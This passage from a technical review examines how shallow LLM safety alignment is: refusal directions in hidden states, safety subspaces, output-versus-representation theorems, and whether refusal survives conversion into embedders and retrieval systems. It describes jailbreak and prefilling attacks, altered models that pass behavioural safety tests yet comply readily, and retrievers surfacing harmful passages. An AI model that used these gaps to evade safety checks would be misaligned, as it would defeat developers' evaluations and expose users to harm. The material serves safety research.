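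The argument then uses the softmax, the formula that turns the output layer's scores, called logits, into probabilities. When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes to the logits hardly change the probabilities. Lyu and colleagues show that the matrix of these sensitivities has a size below $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, so the gradients of late probabilities are small too. They extend this bound over $K$ steps of gradient descent, for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and conclude that late probabilities stay close to the base model's. The result requires a learning rate small enough to keep the whole path of training short but, unlike Young's equilibrium result, doesn't require separate parameters for each position.

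Lyu and colleagues' main assumption is much stronger than their measurements support. On 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, the probabilities that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but settled at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues describe this as support for a softer version of the assumption. The bound on the size of the sensitivity matrix is 0.14 when $\epsilon = 0.01$, but it rises to 1 when $\epsilon = 0.5$, which is no restriction because the matrix never gets that large.

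In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's logit is one minus its probability. A late token with probability 0.5 gets a push of 0.5, while an opening word to which the base model gave a very low probability gets a push of nearly 1. There are also far more late tokens, since a refusal can be long. One of Llama's refusals in Qi and colleagues' paper has 325 tokens. The model's confidence in continuing a refusal once it has begun probably contributes to shallow alignment, but at these probabilities it can't account for all of it.

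The two explanations cover different kinds of training and give different results for some tokens. When an answer is already harmful but its wording is still open, the harm gradient at that point is zero in Young's analysis but substantial in Lyu and colleagues'.

### Directions in the hidden states

Researchers often study refusal inside a model by averaging its hidden states for harmful prompts and subtracting the average for harmless prompts. The result is a refusal direction. Moving a hidden state along this direction tends to make the model refuse, and moving it the opposite way tends to make the model comply. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction could largely control refusal.

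In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that more directions are involved. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. Its average harmfulness score across the attacks fell from 0.65 to 0.05. They then fitted a linear map from the model's hidden states before training to those after it, both taken at the position of the first generated token. The map's main directions show how training moved the states.

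In the later layers, one dominant direction predicted refusals well. Smaller directions at right angles to it responded to particular features of the prompt. In layer 14, one responded most to the words "Imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and another to "happy" and "help", which came from an instruction to begin the reply cheerfully. Removing the trigger words for such directions from a harmful prompt could reduce refusals even after the extra training.

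The starting model was already aligned, so these directions show what another round of safety training adds, not what alignment does to a base model. Pan and colleagues point out that a feature present before training, such as recognising toxic text, may not appear in the shift.

Hidden states can also contain information about harm that never reaches the output, so a model can continue an answer even when its hidden states show that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of answers. From the hidden state at that marker, a simple linear classifier could tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and the two became easier to separate as the answers got longer. The hidden states of the answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal.

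Knowledge that a model refuses to share remains in its hidden states. Researchers have found that linear probes (small classifiers or regressions trained on hidden states) can recover information that the model declines to write. Successful prefilling attacks also suggest this, because a model couldn't complete a dangerous answer if training had erased the knowledge it needed. A written refusal is therefore poor evidence that a program reading the hidden states can't recover the same information.

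### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

If alignment occupied its own set of directions, an engineer could protect it during later training, or remove it without affecting the model's other abilities. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a set in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from the aligned model's and extracted the main directions of the difference. They then trained the aligned models further, on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the resulting weight change that lay along those directions.

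Maths training and harmful training lined up with the alignment directions to a similar degree. The part of the maths update along those directions improved maths more than parts along random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues report that the same part of harmful updates likewise increased harmfulness more, but this effect looks weak in places. When they kept three-quarters of the directions, Llama-3.2 1B scored 3.66 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, against 3.55 and 3.56 for two random controls. The small Qwen model scored 1.90, between controls at 1.92 and 1.83.

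Ponkshe and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the resulting weight change that lay along the alignment directions. Harmfulness and maths ability fell together. They conclude that these directions are simply ones along which changing the weights strongly affects behaviour of any kind. They report a similar overlap in hidden states, where harmful and harmless prompts activated much the same directions.

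This is compatible with Pan and colleagues' results. Two groups of hidden states can vary along the same thousand directions and still differ on average along one of them, which is enough for a classifier to tell them apart. A direction that predicts refusal can also affect other behaviour.

How far refusal can be separated from other abilities varies from model to model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* by adding a refusal direction to hidden states while models answered general-knowledge questions. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained with supervised fine-tuning answered 35.5% correctly with no addition, 16.5% with a moderate one and none with a strong one. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy stayed between 53% and 55% throughout. Qwen3-8B was in between, and its result depended on which layers they changed.

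### Different training, different internals

Nguyen and colleagues mainly compared training methods. They trained the base version of each of the same three models in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning before each decision, and ORPO, a preference method similar to DPO that needs no reference model. They measured the refusal direction in each trained model, then swapped internal activations between harmful and harmless prompts to find which components caused refusals.

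In all three models, each training method produced a different refusal direction, and all of these directions moved away from the base model's. The directions from plain fine-tuning and ORPO were more like each other than like the one from training with reasoning. The components with the strongest effect on refusal also differed. In Llama, after plain fine-tuning, this component was an attention head, which moves information between tokens, and it worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, it was a layer's MLP, which processes each token separately, and it promoted refusal.

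The Qwen3-8B results show why this matters for reuse. On a test of 420 harmful prompts, the version trained with reasoning gave harmful answers to 4.3% and the ORPO version to 3.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet MLPs near the top of the network promoted refusal in the ORPO version, while the MLP in layer 31 strongly suppressed it in the version trained with reasoning. Someone who saw only the harmful-prompt results would have treated the two as equally aligned. The two differed more on a second test of 2,000 jailbreak prompts, with rates of 36.6% for the version trained with reasoning and 18.8% for the ORPO version.

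Training data may explain some of these differences, because ORPO needs pairs of answers and was trained on a different dataset from the other two methods. The measurements are somewhat unstable. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma model twice under matched conditions, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. They also excluded online reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show what RLHF itself does to these components.

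### Refusal is only part of alignment

The evidence doesn't show that alignment is just a filter added to the front of an unchanged base model, even for models whose refusals are shallow. Qi and colleagues studied harmful requests, which a model can refuse correctly and completely with a stock phrase of a few words. Developers also train models to follow instructions, admit uncertainty and treat people fairly, which an opening phrase can't accomplish.

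Young's own analysis predicts a different pattern for such behaviour. Suppose a model writes a 200-word assessment of a job applicant and ends with "interview" or "reject". If the harm is an unfair verdict, and the preceding text leaves that verdict open, the last word contains most of the information about harm. Training against unfair verdicts would then produce its largest gradient at the end of the answer. If the text makes the verdict inevitable earlier, the largest gradient would be at the point where it does so.

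Ponkshe and colleagues found that the directions in which alignment changed the weights also matter for learning maths, which suggests that alignment is not a filter that leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Their finding doesn't show that training altered how the model represents an ordinary web page or a CV. Research on refusal provides little evidence about this, because almost all of it uses harmful prompts and the harmless ones that researchers pair with them.

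## Whether models with similar outputs have similar representations

Comparing two models' outputs is much easier than comparing their hidden states, and RLHF's penalty compares only output probabilities. If similar outputs always came from similar hidden states, a developer could rely on output tests to judge an embedding system built from an aligned model. Identical outputs constrain the last layer's hidden states considerably, but they don't determine the angles between those states, which search systems use. Outputs that are only nearly identical constrain the hidden states less.

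### A change that outputs cannot reveal

A language model multiplies its last hidden state $h$ by the output matrix $W$ to get its logits. Take any invertible matrix $A$, replace $h$ with $Ah$ and replace $W$ with $WA^{-1}$. The logits stay the same:

$$(WA^{-1})(Ah) = Wh$$

So does every probability, every sampled answer and every likelihood score.

The angles between hidden states can change, though. Suppose the states have two dimensions and

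$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix leaves the vector (1, 0) unchanged and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1). The angle between the two shrinks from 90 to 45 degrees, and their cosine similarity rises from 0 to about 0.71.

Suppose (1, 0) is a search query and two passages are at (0, 1) and (1, −1). Before the change, their cosines with the query are 0 and 0.71, so the second passage ranks first. After the change, the passages are at (1, 1) and (0, −1) and their cosines are 0.71 and 0, so the order reverses. Two models that write exactly the same text can therefore return search results in opposite orders.

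A linear classifier is easier to preserve under this change than a cosine because it has weights that can be adjusted. It scores a state by multiplying it by a row of weights $c$, and replacing $c$ with $cA^{-1}$ gives every changed state its old score. Training a new classifier on the changed states can find these new weights, but the old classifier would fail if used unadjusted.

One can define a similarity between hidden states that depends only on the model's outputs. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses a "causal inner product", which compares the output vectors of tokens after correcting for how those vectors vary together across the vocabulary. The corresponding formula for two hidden states is the covariance of their logits over all tokens. Since $A$ changes no logits, it can't change this covariance. But ordinary search systems use plain cosine similarity.

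Real transformers allow fewer of these hidden changes. Just before the output matrix, models such as Qwen3-8B rescale each state to a standard length and then multiply every coordinate by its own learned constant. The matrix $A$ above would stretch some states more than others, and the rescaling prevents that. Rotations are still possible, but they don't change cosines.

The learned constants allow the representations to differ even more. An engineer could triple one of them and divide the matching column of $W$ by three without changing any output. The states (1, 1) and (1, −1) would become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine similarity would rise from 0 to 0.8. Embedding software commonly takes its vector after the model applies these constants, so the change would affect search.

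RLHF has no reason to make such a change deliberately. The example only shows that an output test couldn't detect it.

### What identical outputs do fix

Choose a reference token $y_0$. The softmax formula gives, for any other token $y$,

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)} = (w_y - w_{y_0})\cdot h(x)$$

This is one linear equation in the coordinates of $h(x)$. Solving for a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates takes 4,096 such equations, and Qwen3-8B's vocabulary of 151,936 tokens provides many more. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses this to prove that a model's output probabilities reveal its final hidden state, up to a linear transformation.

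Now take a second model with exactly the same probabilities for every prompt. Write $L$ for the matrix whose rows are the chosen differences $w_y - w_{y_0}$, and $L'$ and $h'$ for the second model's versions. Both models give the same log-ratios, so $Lh = L'h'$ and therefore

$$h(x) = L^{-1}L'\,h'(x)$$

The same matrix works for every prompt. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) also points out that the hidden state is fixed only up to an invertible transformation. If two models' outputs are exactly equal, their hidden states can therefore differ only in the ways described above.

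The argument needs $L$ to be invertible. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, state this requirement as a "diversity condition". The differences between prompts' hidden states must span the whole representation space, and so must the differences between tokens' output vectors. They consider this easy to satisfy for language models, which have far more tokens than dimensions.

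Under this condition, anything a linear classifier can read from one model's last layer, a retrained classifier can read from the other's.

### Nearly identical outputs

An aligned model's outputs always differ from its base model's, so the relevant results are those about small differences. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence between two models' outputs doesn't guarantee similar representations. For any positive bound on the divergence, there are two models within it whose hidden states no linear map can match. The theorem requires the vocabulary to have at least one more token than the hidden states have dimensions.

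A small example shows how their construction works. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, whose output vectors point in the four compass directions and all have length $\rho$. There are four prompts, one for each token, and each prompt's hidden state has length 1 and points towards the token it predicts. The two models differ only in where they put the tokens:

| | East | North | West | South |
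|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | cat | dog | car | van |
| Second model | cat | car | dog | van |

With $\rho = 10$, both models give the predicted token a probability of about 0.9999. They differ only in how they divide the remaining probability among the other tokens. When both predict "cat", the first model gives "dog" a probability of about 0.000045, and the second gives it about two in a billion. For "car", these probabilities are swapped. The KL divergence between the models is only 0.00045 nats.

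Their hidden states differ a lot. The "cat" and "dog" prompts are at right angles in the first model and point in opposite directions in the second. In a search with the "cat" prompt as the query, the "dog" prompt would tie for the closest result in the first model and come last in the second. No linear map can turn the first model's states into the second's. The "car" state is the negative of the "cat" state in the first model, and a linear map would preserve that relation, but the two are at right angles in the second model.

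Lengthening the token vectors brings the outputs closer together without changing any hidden state. At $\rho = 20$, the divergence falls to about 0.00000004 nats.

Nielsen and colleagues ran their own simulation and measured the similarity between two sets of states by the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map turns one set into the other and 0 when the two have no linear relation.

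| Length of the output vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

They also looked for the effect in trained networks. Two image classifiers with two-dimensional representations, trained separately on the same ten classes, had almost equal test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. In one classifier's representation, trucks lay between cars and ships, while in the other's they lay between cars and horses. The mean canonical correlation between the two representations was 0.55.

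This experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem. The two classifiers had similar accuracy, but their output probabilities differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1 nats. Their representations also had only two dimensions, which leaves little room to arrange ten classes. In separate experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations, and language models are very wide.

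### A distance that does limit the difference

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove a positive result for a different measure. For each prompt, shift each model's logits so that they add up to zero, then take the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists. The squared logit distance $d^2$ is the average of its square over prompts. They show that

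$$\text{mean canonical correlation} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{d^2}{m\mu}$$

where $m$ is the number of dimensions and $\mu$ is the smallest variance of the logits along any of the $m$ directions in which they vary. If the logits are close enough, the hidden states must be nearly linear transformations of each other.

The two theorems are compatible because the measures treat unlikely tokens differently. KL divergence weights each token's change by its probability, so it barely changes when the probability of "dog" falls from 45 in a million to 2 in a billion. Logit distance counts every token equally. In the compass example, it doubles from about 14 at $\rho = 10$ to 28 at $\rho = 20$, while the KL divergence falls by a factor of about 11,000. The new theorem gives no guarantee in this example, since $m\mu$ and $d^2$ are both 200 at $\rho = 10$, and the actual correlation is 0.5.

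A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance if no token is too unlikely. Suppose both models give every token a probability of at least $\tau$, with $\tau$ below one third. Then

$$d^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

For Qwen3-8B's vocabulary, $\tau$ can't exceed 1/151,936, so the multiplier is at least 86 million. A divergence of 0.02 nats would allow a squared logit distance of 1.7 million. The paper also shows that the dependence on $\tau$ can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors, so a better proof wouldn't help much.

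To see whether this matters in practice, the same team trained student image models to copy a teacher's outputs. The teacher recognised 33 kinds of bird, and a linear classifier could also predict an attribute such as crest colour from the teacher's hidden states. The team trained some students to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher and others to minimise a distance between logits.

| | Bird accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
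|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| KL student | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Logit student | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The last row is for students that minimised the sum of absolute differences between logits. Random guessing would get about 0.03 of the attributes right, so the KL students kept almost no information about the attributes, though they named birds slightly better than the teacher.

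Part of the gap may come from how well each kind of training worked. On this dataset, the logit students also ended up with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it, so the KL students weren't as close to the teacher as they could have been. The experiment still shows that ordinary training on KL divergence can lose the information. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment on language models, which the paper leaves for future work.

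### What the theorems imply for RLHF's penalty

RLHF's KL penalty can limit how much the probability of any set of responses changes, but it doesn't usefully limit how far the last layer's hidden states move. The penalty is an average over responses the aligned model would write, so tokens the model would almost never write barely affect it. The hidden states can therefore move far while the penalty stays small, if the move mainly changes the probabilities of those tokens.

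RLHF probably changes representations much less than the theorem allows. The theorem proves only that models with similar outputs and very different representations exist. The image students had to build their representations from the teacher's outputs, but an aligned model starts as an exact copy of its reference and usually moves away from it in small steps. Swapping the representations of "dog" and "car" throughout the network would take large changes that serve no purpose.

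The formula for the best policy also limits how far the log-odds between two possible next tokens can move from the reference's. At the exact optimum, they can differ by at most the range of the reward divided by $\lambda$, which is 5 if rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The compass example at $\rho = 10$ exceeds that limit, because the log-odds of "dog" against "car" after the "cat" prompt change by 20. Real training may not enforce the limit, though, because a model that learns from its own samples will almost never sample a token with a probability of two in a billion.

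A developer could measure the logit distance between the base and aligned models on web pages or CVs. A small enough distance would be good evidence that linear classifiers can be retrained successfully. It wouldn't show that search results stay the same, since the matrix $A$ changed their order at a logit distance of exactly zero. Comparing the two models' search results directly is simpler and more informative for that purpose. Both theorems cover only the last layer, and Nielsen and colleagues describe the extension to earlier layers as an open problem.

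### An internal score for expertise

Bias checks usually measure something much coarser than a model's full output distribution, such as the difficulty of its answers or the share of applicants it accepts. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) compares such measurements with middle-layer hidden states in three instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

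They wrote one set of sentences in which a speaker claims expertise, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another in which the speaker is a beginner. The difference between the two sets' average hidden states gives an expertise direction $e$, built in the same way as a refusal direction. A prompt's expertise score is the length of its last token's hidden state along that direction:

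$$E = h \cdot \frac{e}{\lVert e \rVert}$$

The main experiment used 2,000 work questions, 100 for each of 20 occupations. Fuentes and Mueller added a sentence about the user to each question, such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer", and changed only the demographic term between versions. They generated five answers to each version and measured their reading level, $L$, as the average of two standard formulas, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level and the Dale–Chall score. Both rise with sentence length. Flesch–Kincaid also rises with syllables per word, and Dale–Chall with the percentage of words outside a list that American nine- and ten-year-olds know.

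The expertise score passed some basic checks. It was higher when the user's stated occupation matched the question, and higher for adults than for children. Graduates scored higher than people who hadn't been to college, except in Gemma-2-2B. Adding a multiple of $e$ to the hidden states as the model writes (steering) raised the reading level of the answers, and subtracting it lowered it.

Fuentes and Mueller report that race and gender also shifted the expertise score, while the reading level hardly changed. Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Hispanic, Black and low-income users, so the shifts didn't follow one stereotype. Income affected the answers as well as the internal score. Stating the user's occupation generally reduced the differences in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but often increased them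 in Gemma-2-9B.

They also compared these models with their base versions. Instruction tuning, which is meant partly to improve fairness, generally raised the expertise scores but left the order of the demographic groups mostly unchanged, so the internal differences remained. It also introduced a difference by income in the reading level of the answers.

### Steering the hiring decision

Fuentes and Mueller then gave the models 111 CVs for an IT job, each in four versions whose names suggested a Black or White man or woman, and asked them to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to hire the candidate. They steered the models with the same expertise direction. The table gives the share of candidates accepted.

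| Model | Steered towards expertise | No steering | Steered away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

Subtracting a second direction, built from CVs that did or didn't match the advertised job, had smaller effects on the two Gemma models but reduced Llama's acceptance rate to 2.7%. Without steering, acceptance rates didn't differ significantly by race or gender. However, with 111 CVs per group, the confidence intervals for the Gemma models extend roughly eight or nine percentage points either side, so the test could have missed moderate differences.

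These results show that the expertise direction can affect hiring decisions, but not that demographic differences along it do. In the experiments on work questions, steering added or subtracted five or ten times the average difference between the expert and beginner sentences, and a name on a CV may have a far smaller effect.

The paper is also inconsistent about whether such differences exist. Its main text concludes that internal signals for hiring differ between demographic groups, but its appendix reports no significant differences for either direction. Gemma-2-2B's average expertise scores for the four groups are all between 34.91 and 35.07. For the work questions, the text describes racial differences in the expertise score, but the caption to the same results reports no significant differences by gender or race, without specifying the measure.

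It is also unclear what the score measures. Directions for leadership, problem solving and other job-related qualities overlap heavily with the one for expertise, so a higher score might reflect a generally favourable impression of the user. In Llama, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, although steering towards expertise made the model accept more people. Any change of wording also alters the last hidden state, and so probably moves it somewhat along any given direction. Repeating the measurement along random directions would show how much of the movement is specific to expertise.

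Another weakness of the score is that the size of a demographic gap depends partly on how a model happens to arrange its representation space. At the last layer, applying the map $A$ turns $h$ into $Ah$ and the recomputed direction $e$ into $Ae$, and the length of $Ah$ along $Ae$ generally differs from the length of $h$ along $e$. Scores from different models therefore shouldn't be compared as if they were on the same scale.

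The hiring results don't support a finding of hidden bias. The work questions support the narrower conclusion that equal reading levels don't show that a model processes two users' prompts the same way.

### Equal refusals with different vulnerability

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, deliberately created a gap between behaviour and internal safety. They trained altered versions of three small aligned models, and these versions refused direct harmful requests at least as often as the originals. A classifier trained on each original model's hidden states also gave the altered version almost the same scores as the original. But when they disturbed the hidden states or trained the models further on harmful answers, the altered versions began to comply much more readily.

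Neither the refusal tests nor the classifier revealed the difference, so a modified model that matches the original on both may still be easier to misuse. The classifier failed even though Jiang and colleagues hadn't trained the altered models to evade it. It had learned to separate refusals from compliant answers, which is a different task from predicting how easily a refusal would turn into compliance.

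The experiment shows that such models can exist, but Jiang and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces them. They applied the same checks to five released models of seven to nine billion parameters, four of them aligned and one with its alignment removed. None of the aligned models showed a large gap of this kind, though Qwen2.5-7B was somewhat more sensitive to a push towards harmful behaviour than to a random one.

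## What embeddings made from aligned models keep

Many embedding models begin as aligned chat models. Engineers then change how the model reads text and train it on a new objective, so any effect of alignment on the hidden states also has to survive this conversion. Tests with harmful search queries suggest that refusal mostly doesn't survive it.

### From chat model to embedder

*LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024) describes how to convert ordinary language models into embedding models. Three of the four models they converted were instruction-tuned chat models, including Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

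The recipe first changes the model's attention so that each token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. In "the bank of the river", the hidden state at "bank" can then reflect "river". Most models get worse at first because they were not trained to use later tokens. The second step therefore hides some tokens in Wikipedia text and trains the model to predict them from the words on both sides.

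The third step trains whole-sentence vectors. The model processes each sentence twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off each time, which produces two slightly different vectors. Training pulls these two together and pushes them away from the vectors of other sentences. A final, optional step does the same with about 1.5 million labelled examples, such as questions and the passages that answer them.

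BehnamGhader and colleagues get one vector per text by averaging the hidden states of all tokens except those in the instruction, which worked better than using the last token's state. Zhang and colleagues made the opposite choices for Qwen3 Embedding, keeping the original attention and using only the end marker's hidden state.

The table shows the average score on 15 retrieval tests, out of 100, after each stage of the LLM2Vec recipe.

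| Stage | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original attention | 10.43 | 15.17 |
| Full attention, no training | 15.84 | 3.90 |
| After predicting hidden tokens | 19.74 | 24.75 |
| After training on single sentences | 38.05 | 39.19 |
| After training on labelled pairs | 56.05 | 56.71 |

Training on labelled pairs matters most. Llama-3 scored 55.42 when it was trained directly on these pairs, without the earlier steps and with its original attention. A chat model's own hidden states work poorly for search, so most of the arrangement of embeddings that a search system relies on comes from this training.

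### What the contrastive loss rewards

The last two steps use contrastive training, which compares a matching pair of texts with pairs that don't match. For a query $q$, a matching document $d^+$ and a set $N$ of other documents, the standard loss is

$$L = -\log\frac{\exp\big(s(q,d^+)/\tau\big)}{\exp\big(s(q,d^+)/\tau\big) + \sum_{d^-\in N}\exp\big(s(q,d^-)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity between two embeddings. The temperature $\tau$ is a small positive number, and lowering it makes the loss more sensitive to small differences in similarity.

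Suppose a user searches for how to open a locked door without a key. The query's similarity is 0.7 to a passage of instructions, 0.5 to a history of locks and 0.2 to a soup recipe. The instructions are the labelled match. With $\tau = 0.1$, the three exponentials are about 1,097, 148 and 7, so the fraction is 0.876 and the loss is 0.133. If training raises the similarity to the instructions to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.051.

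Write $p_i$ for document $i$'s share of the total in the denominator. The gradient is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s(q,d_i)} = \frac{p_i - y_i}{\tau}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the labelled match and 0 for every other document. Training raises the match's similarity and lowers the others', and the size of each push depends only on the current similarities. A query about soup with the same three similarities would produce exactly the same loss and the same pushes. The formula has no term for whether the query is dangerous or whether anyone should answer it.

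The same formula could teach a model to avoid harmful passages if the labels were different. For example, someone could mark a page about hiring a locksmith as the match and the break-in instructions as a negative. But the labels in ordinary retrieval data record only whether a passage is relevant.

Zhang and colleagues add terms to the loss that compare each query with the other queries in the batch, and each matching document with the other documents. The loss ignores any supposed negative that scores more than 0.1 above the match, because it is probably a mislabeled relevant document. None of these additions concerns harm. Qwen3-32B wrote about 150 million of their training pairs. It may have declined to write some harmful queries, but that would only leave gaps in the data, without teaching the embedder to refuse.

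Unlike RLHF, contrastive training has no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) notes that language models lose the ability to generate text after training on embeddings alone, and adds a separate training stage to restore it.

### Searching for harmful passages

In *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) tested embedders on harmful searches. They took 520 requests from AdvBench, an existing set of harmful prompts, and had Mistral-7B-Instruct write an article fulfilling each one. To build their test, AdvBench-IR, they cut the articles into 1,796 passages of at most 100 tokens and mixed these with Wikipedia passages.

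They ran the queries through six retrievers. Two, LLM2Vec and Promptriever, started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained for safety. NV-Embed and BGE-en-icl started from language models without safety training, and DPR and Contriever are older systems that don't use large language models. The table gives percentages of queries. Its last column shows how often the first result answered an ordinary factual question from the Natural Questions dataset.

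| Retriever | Matching harmful passage first | Matching harmful passage in top five | Any harmful passage first | Ordinary question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec | 61.35 | 81.92 | 99.04 | 50.91 |
| Promptriever | 49.23 | 78.08 | 99.42 | 50.22 |
| NV-Embed | 59.04 | 78.46 | 97.50 | 59.61 |
| BGE-en-icl | 52.69 | 78.46 | 93.85 | 62.66 |
| Contriever | 50.19 | 71.92 | 90.77 | 40.58 |
| DPR | 15.96 | 34.42 | 43.08 | 44.52 |

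LLM2Vec and Promptriever, both built on the same safety-trained model, ranked the matching passage first for 55.3% of queries on average, compared with 55.9% for NV-Embed and BGE-en-icl. LLM2Vec and Promptriever differ from each other by 12 percentage points, so how a model is converted into a retriever clearly affects the result.

Promptriever also follows a searcher's detailed instructions well when they describe a particular kind of harmful passage. BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy generated ten different passages for each of 50 harmful requests and wrote a detailed query for each passage, such as one asking for a method that uses particular materials. The passage that a query described had an average rank of 2.09, where 0 is the top rank.

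Results varied by topic. For chemical and biological weapons and drugs, Promptriever ranked the matching passage first for only 28% of queries. This isn't good evidence that safety training still had an effect, because BGE-en-icl, which isn't built on a safety-trained model, did so for only 25%, and the category has just 32 queries.

### What the test can't separate

BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy conclude that safety training transfers poorly to retrieval. Their results fit that conclusion, but they are also consistent with safety training having a smaller effect that is hidden by differences in how well the models search.

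A retriever that is better at finding passages is generally better at finding harmful ones too. Across the six systems, top-five scores on harmful queries correlate with top-five scores on ordinary questions from Natural Questions (0.68) and TriviaQA (0.83). Six systems are too few to measure this well, and the two older ones account for much of the pattern. Among the four newer retrievers, LLM2Vec found harmful passages most often, although it was well behind NV-Embed and BGE-en-icl on ordinary questions. If alignment made LLM2Vec less likely to find harmful passages, the effect was too small to show up in this comparison.

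The collection also made harmful passages unusually easy to find. A language model wrote each one to fulfil a particular request, often in a similar four-step format. BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy acknowledge that retrievers may favour machine-written text. For most queries, Wikipedia probably had nothing close to what was requested, which would help explain why the newer retrievers ranked some harmful passage first in nearly every search. A preference for safe passages could show up only if the collection contained safe passages on the same subject, such as advice on protecting a database from the attack in the query.

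They also didn't put a base model through the same recipe as its aligned version, so their results can't show how much harmful retrieval alignment prevented, if any. (A later section describes that experiment.)

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, made matched comparisons, but on ordinary tasks. They paired models with further-trained versions of themselves and converted both into embedders in the same way. In four pairs, the extra training was reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, which is related to RLHF but needs no human judgments. Within each of these pairs, the embedders' average scores differed by less than 0.7 points on each of three benchmarks. *Promptriever* (2024) similarly reports comparable retrieval performance when its recipe starts from different language models.

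If RLHF behaves like the reinforcement learning in these pairs, an embedder made from an aligned model would search much like one made from its base model. But Chan and colleagues' fifth pair shows that earlier training can make a large difference. It compares Qwen3-0.6B with its base version, which they say differ by supervised fine-tuning. The embedder from the fine-tuned model scored 41.5 on a multilingual benchmark, against 53.5 for the one from the base model, but scored slightly higher on the other two benchmarks. This is only one pair of very small models.

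Chan and colleagues also compared the vectors themselves. Contrastive training brought the models in each reinforcement-learning pair back into close agreement overall, but didn't restore the agreement between their lists of nearest neighbours. Two embedders with the same average score can therefore give different results for a particular query. None of the study's benchmarks tests whether those differences make harmful passages more or less likely.

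### Harmful passages in a chat model's prompt

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chat model writes an answer from search results. A harmful passage can then reach the user through the answer as well as through the search results themselves. BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy tested this with three chat models. They used NV-Embed to find up to ten passages for each AdvBench query, put these in the prompt, and had LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, judge the answers.

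Adding passages made all three models' answers more harmful. With ten passages, LlamaGuard flagged 67.12% of the answers from Llama3-8B-Instruct.

Llama's weights hadn't changed and it was still generating text, so this failure comes from the inputs. Safety tests that only ask dangerous questions don't cover prompts that already contain the answer. Summarising ten passages is also easier than producing dangerous instructions from memory, and models in such systems are trained or prompted to summarise.

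The 67% figure may overstate the additional harm. A person who can see the search results already has the instructions, so a summary of them adds only convenience. The danger is greater when the system hides its sources and the chat model's refusals are the last safeguard, because those refusals often failed in the experiment.

### Embedding the answer instead of the query

A later method, *LLM2VEC-GEN* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2026), trains an embedder to represent the answer a chat model would give to a query. If the model would refuse, the embedding should represent a refusal.

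They begin by having the chat model answer 160,000 questions. A second embedder, the teacher, turns each answer $r$ into a vector $e$. They then add ten new tokens to the end of each question and run the chat model over the result. Small extra layers convert the hidden states at these ten positions into a single vector $\hat e$, and also into ten vectors $c_1,\dots,c_{10}$ that the model can take as input. The loss has two parts:

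$$L = \lVert e - \hat e\rVert^2 \;-\; \sum_j \log P(r_j \mid c_1,\dots,c_{10}, r_{<j})$$

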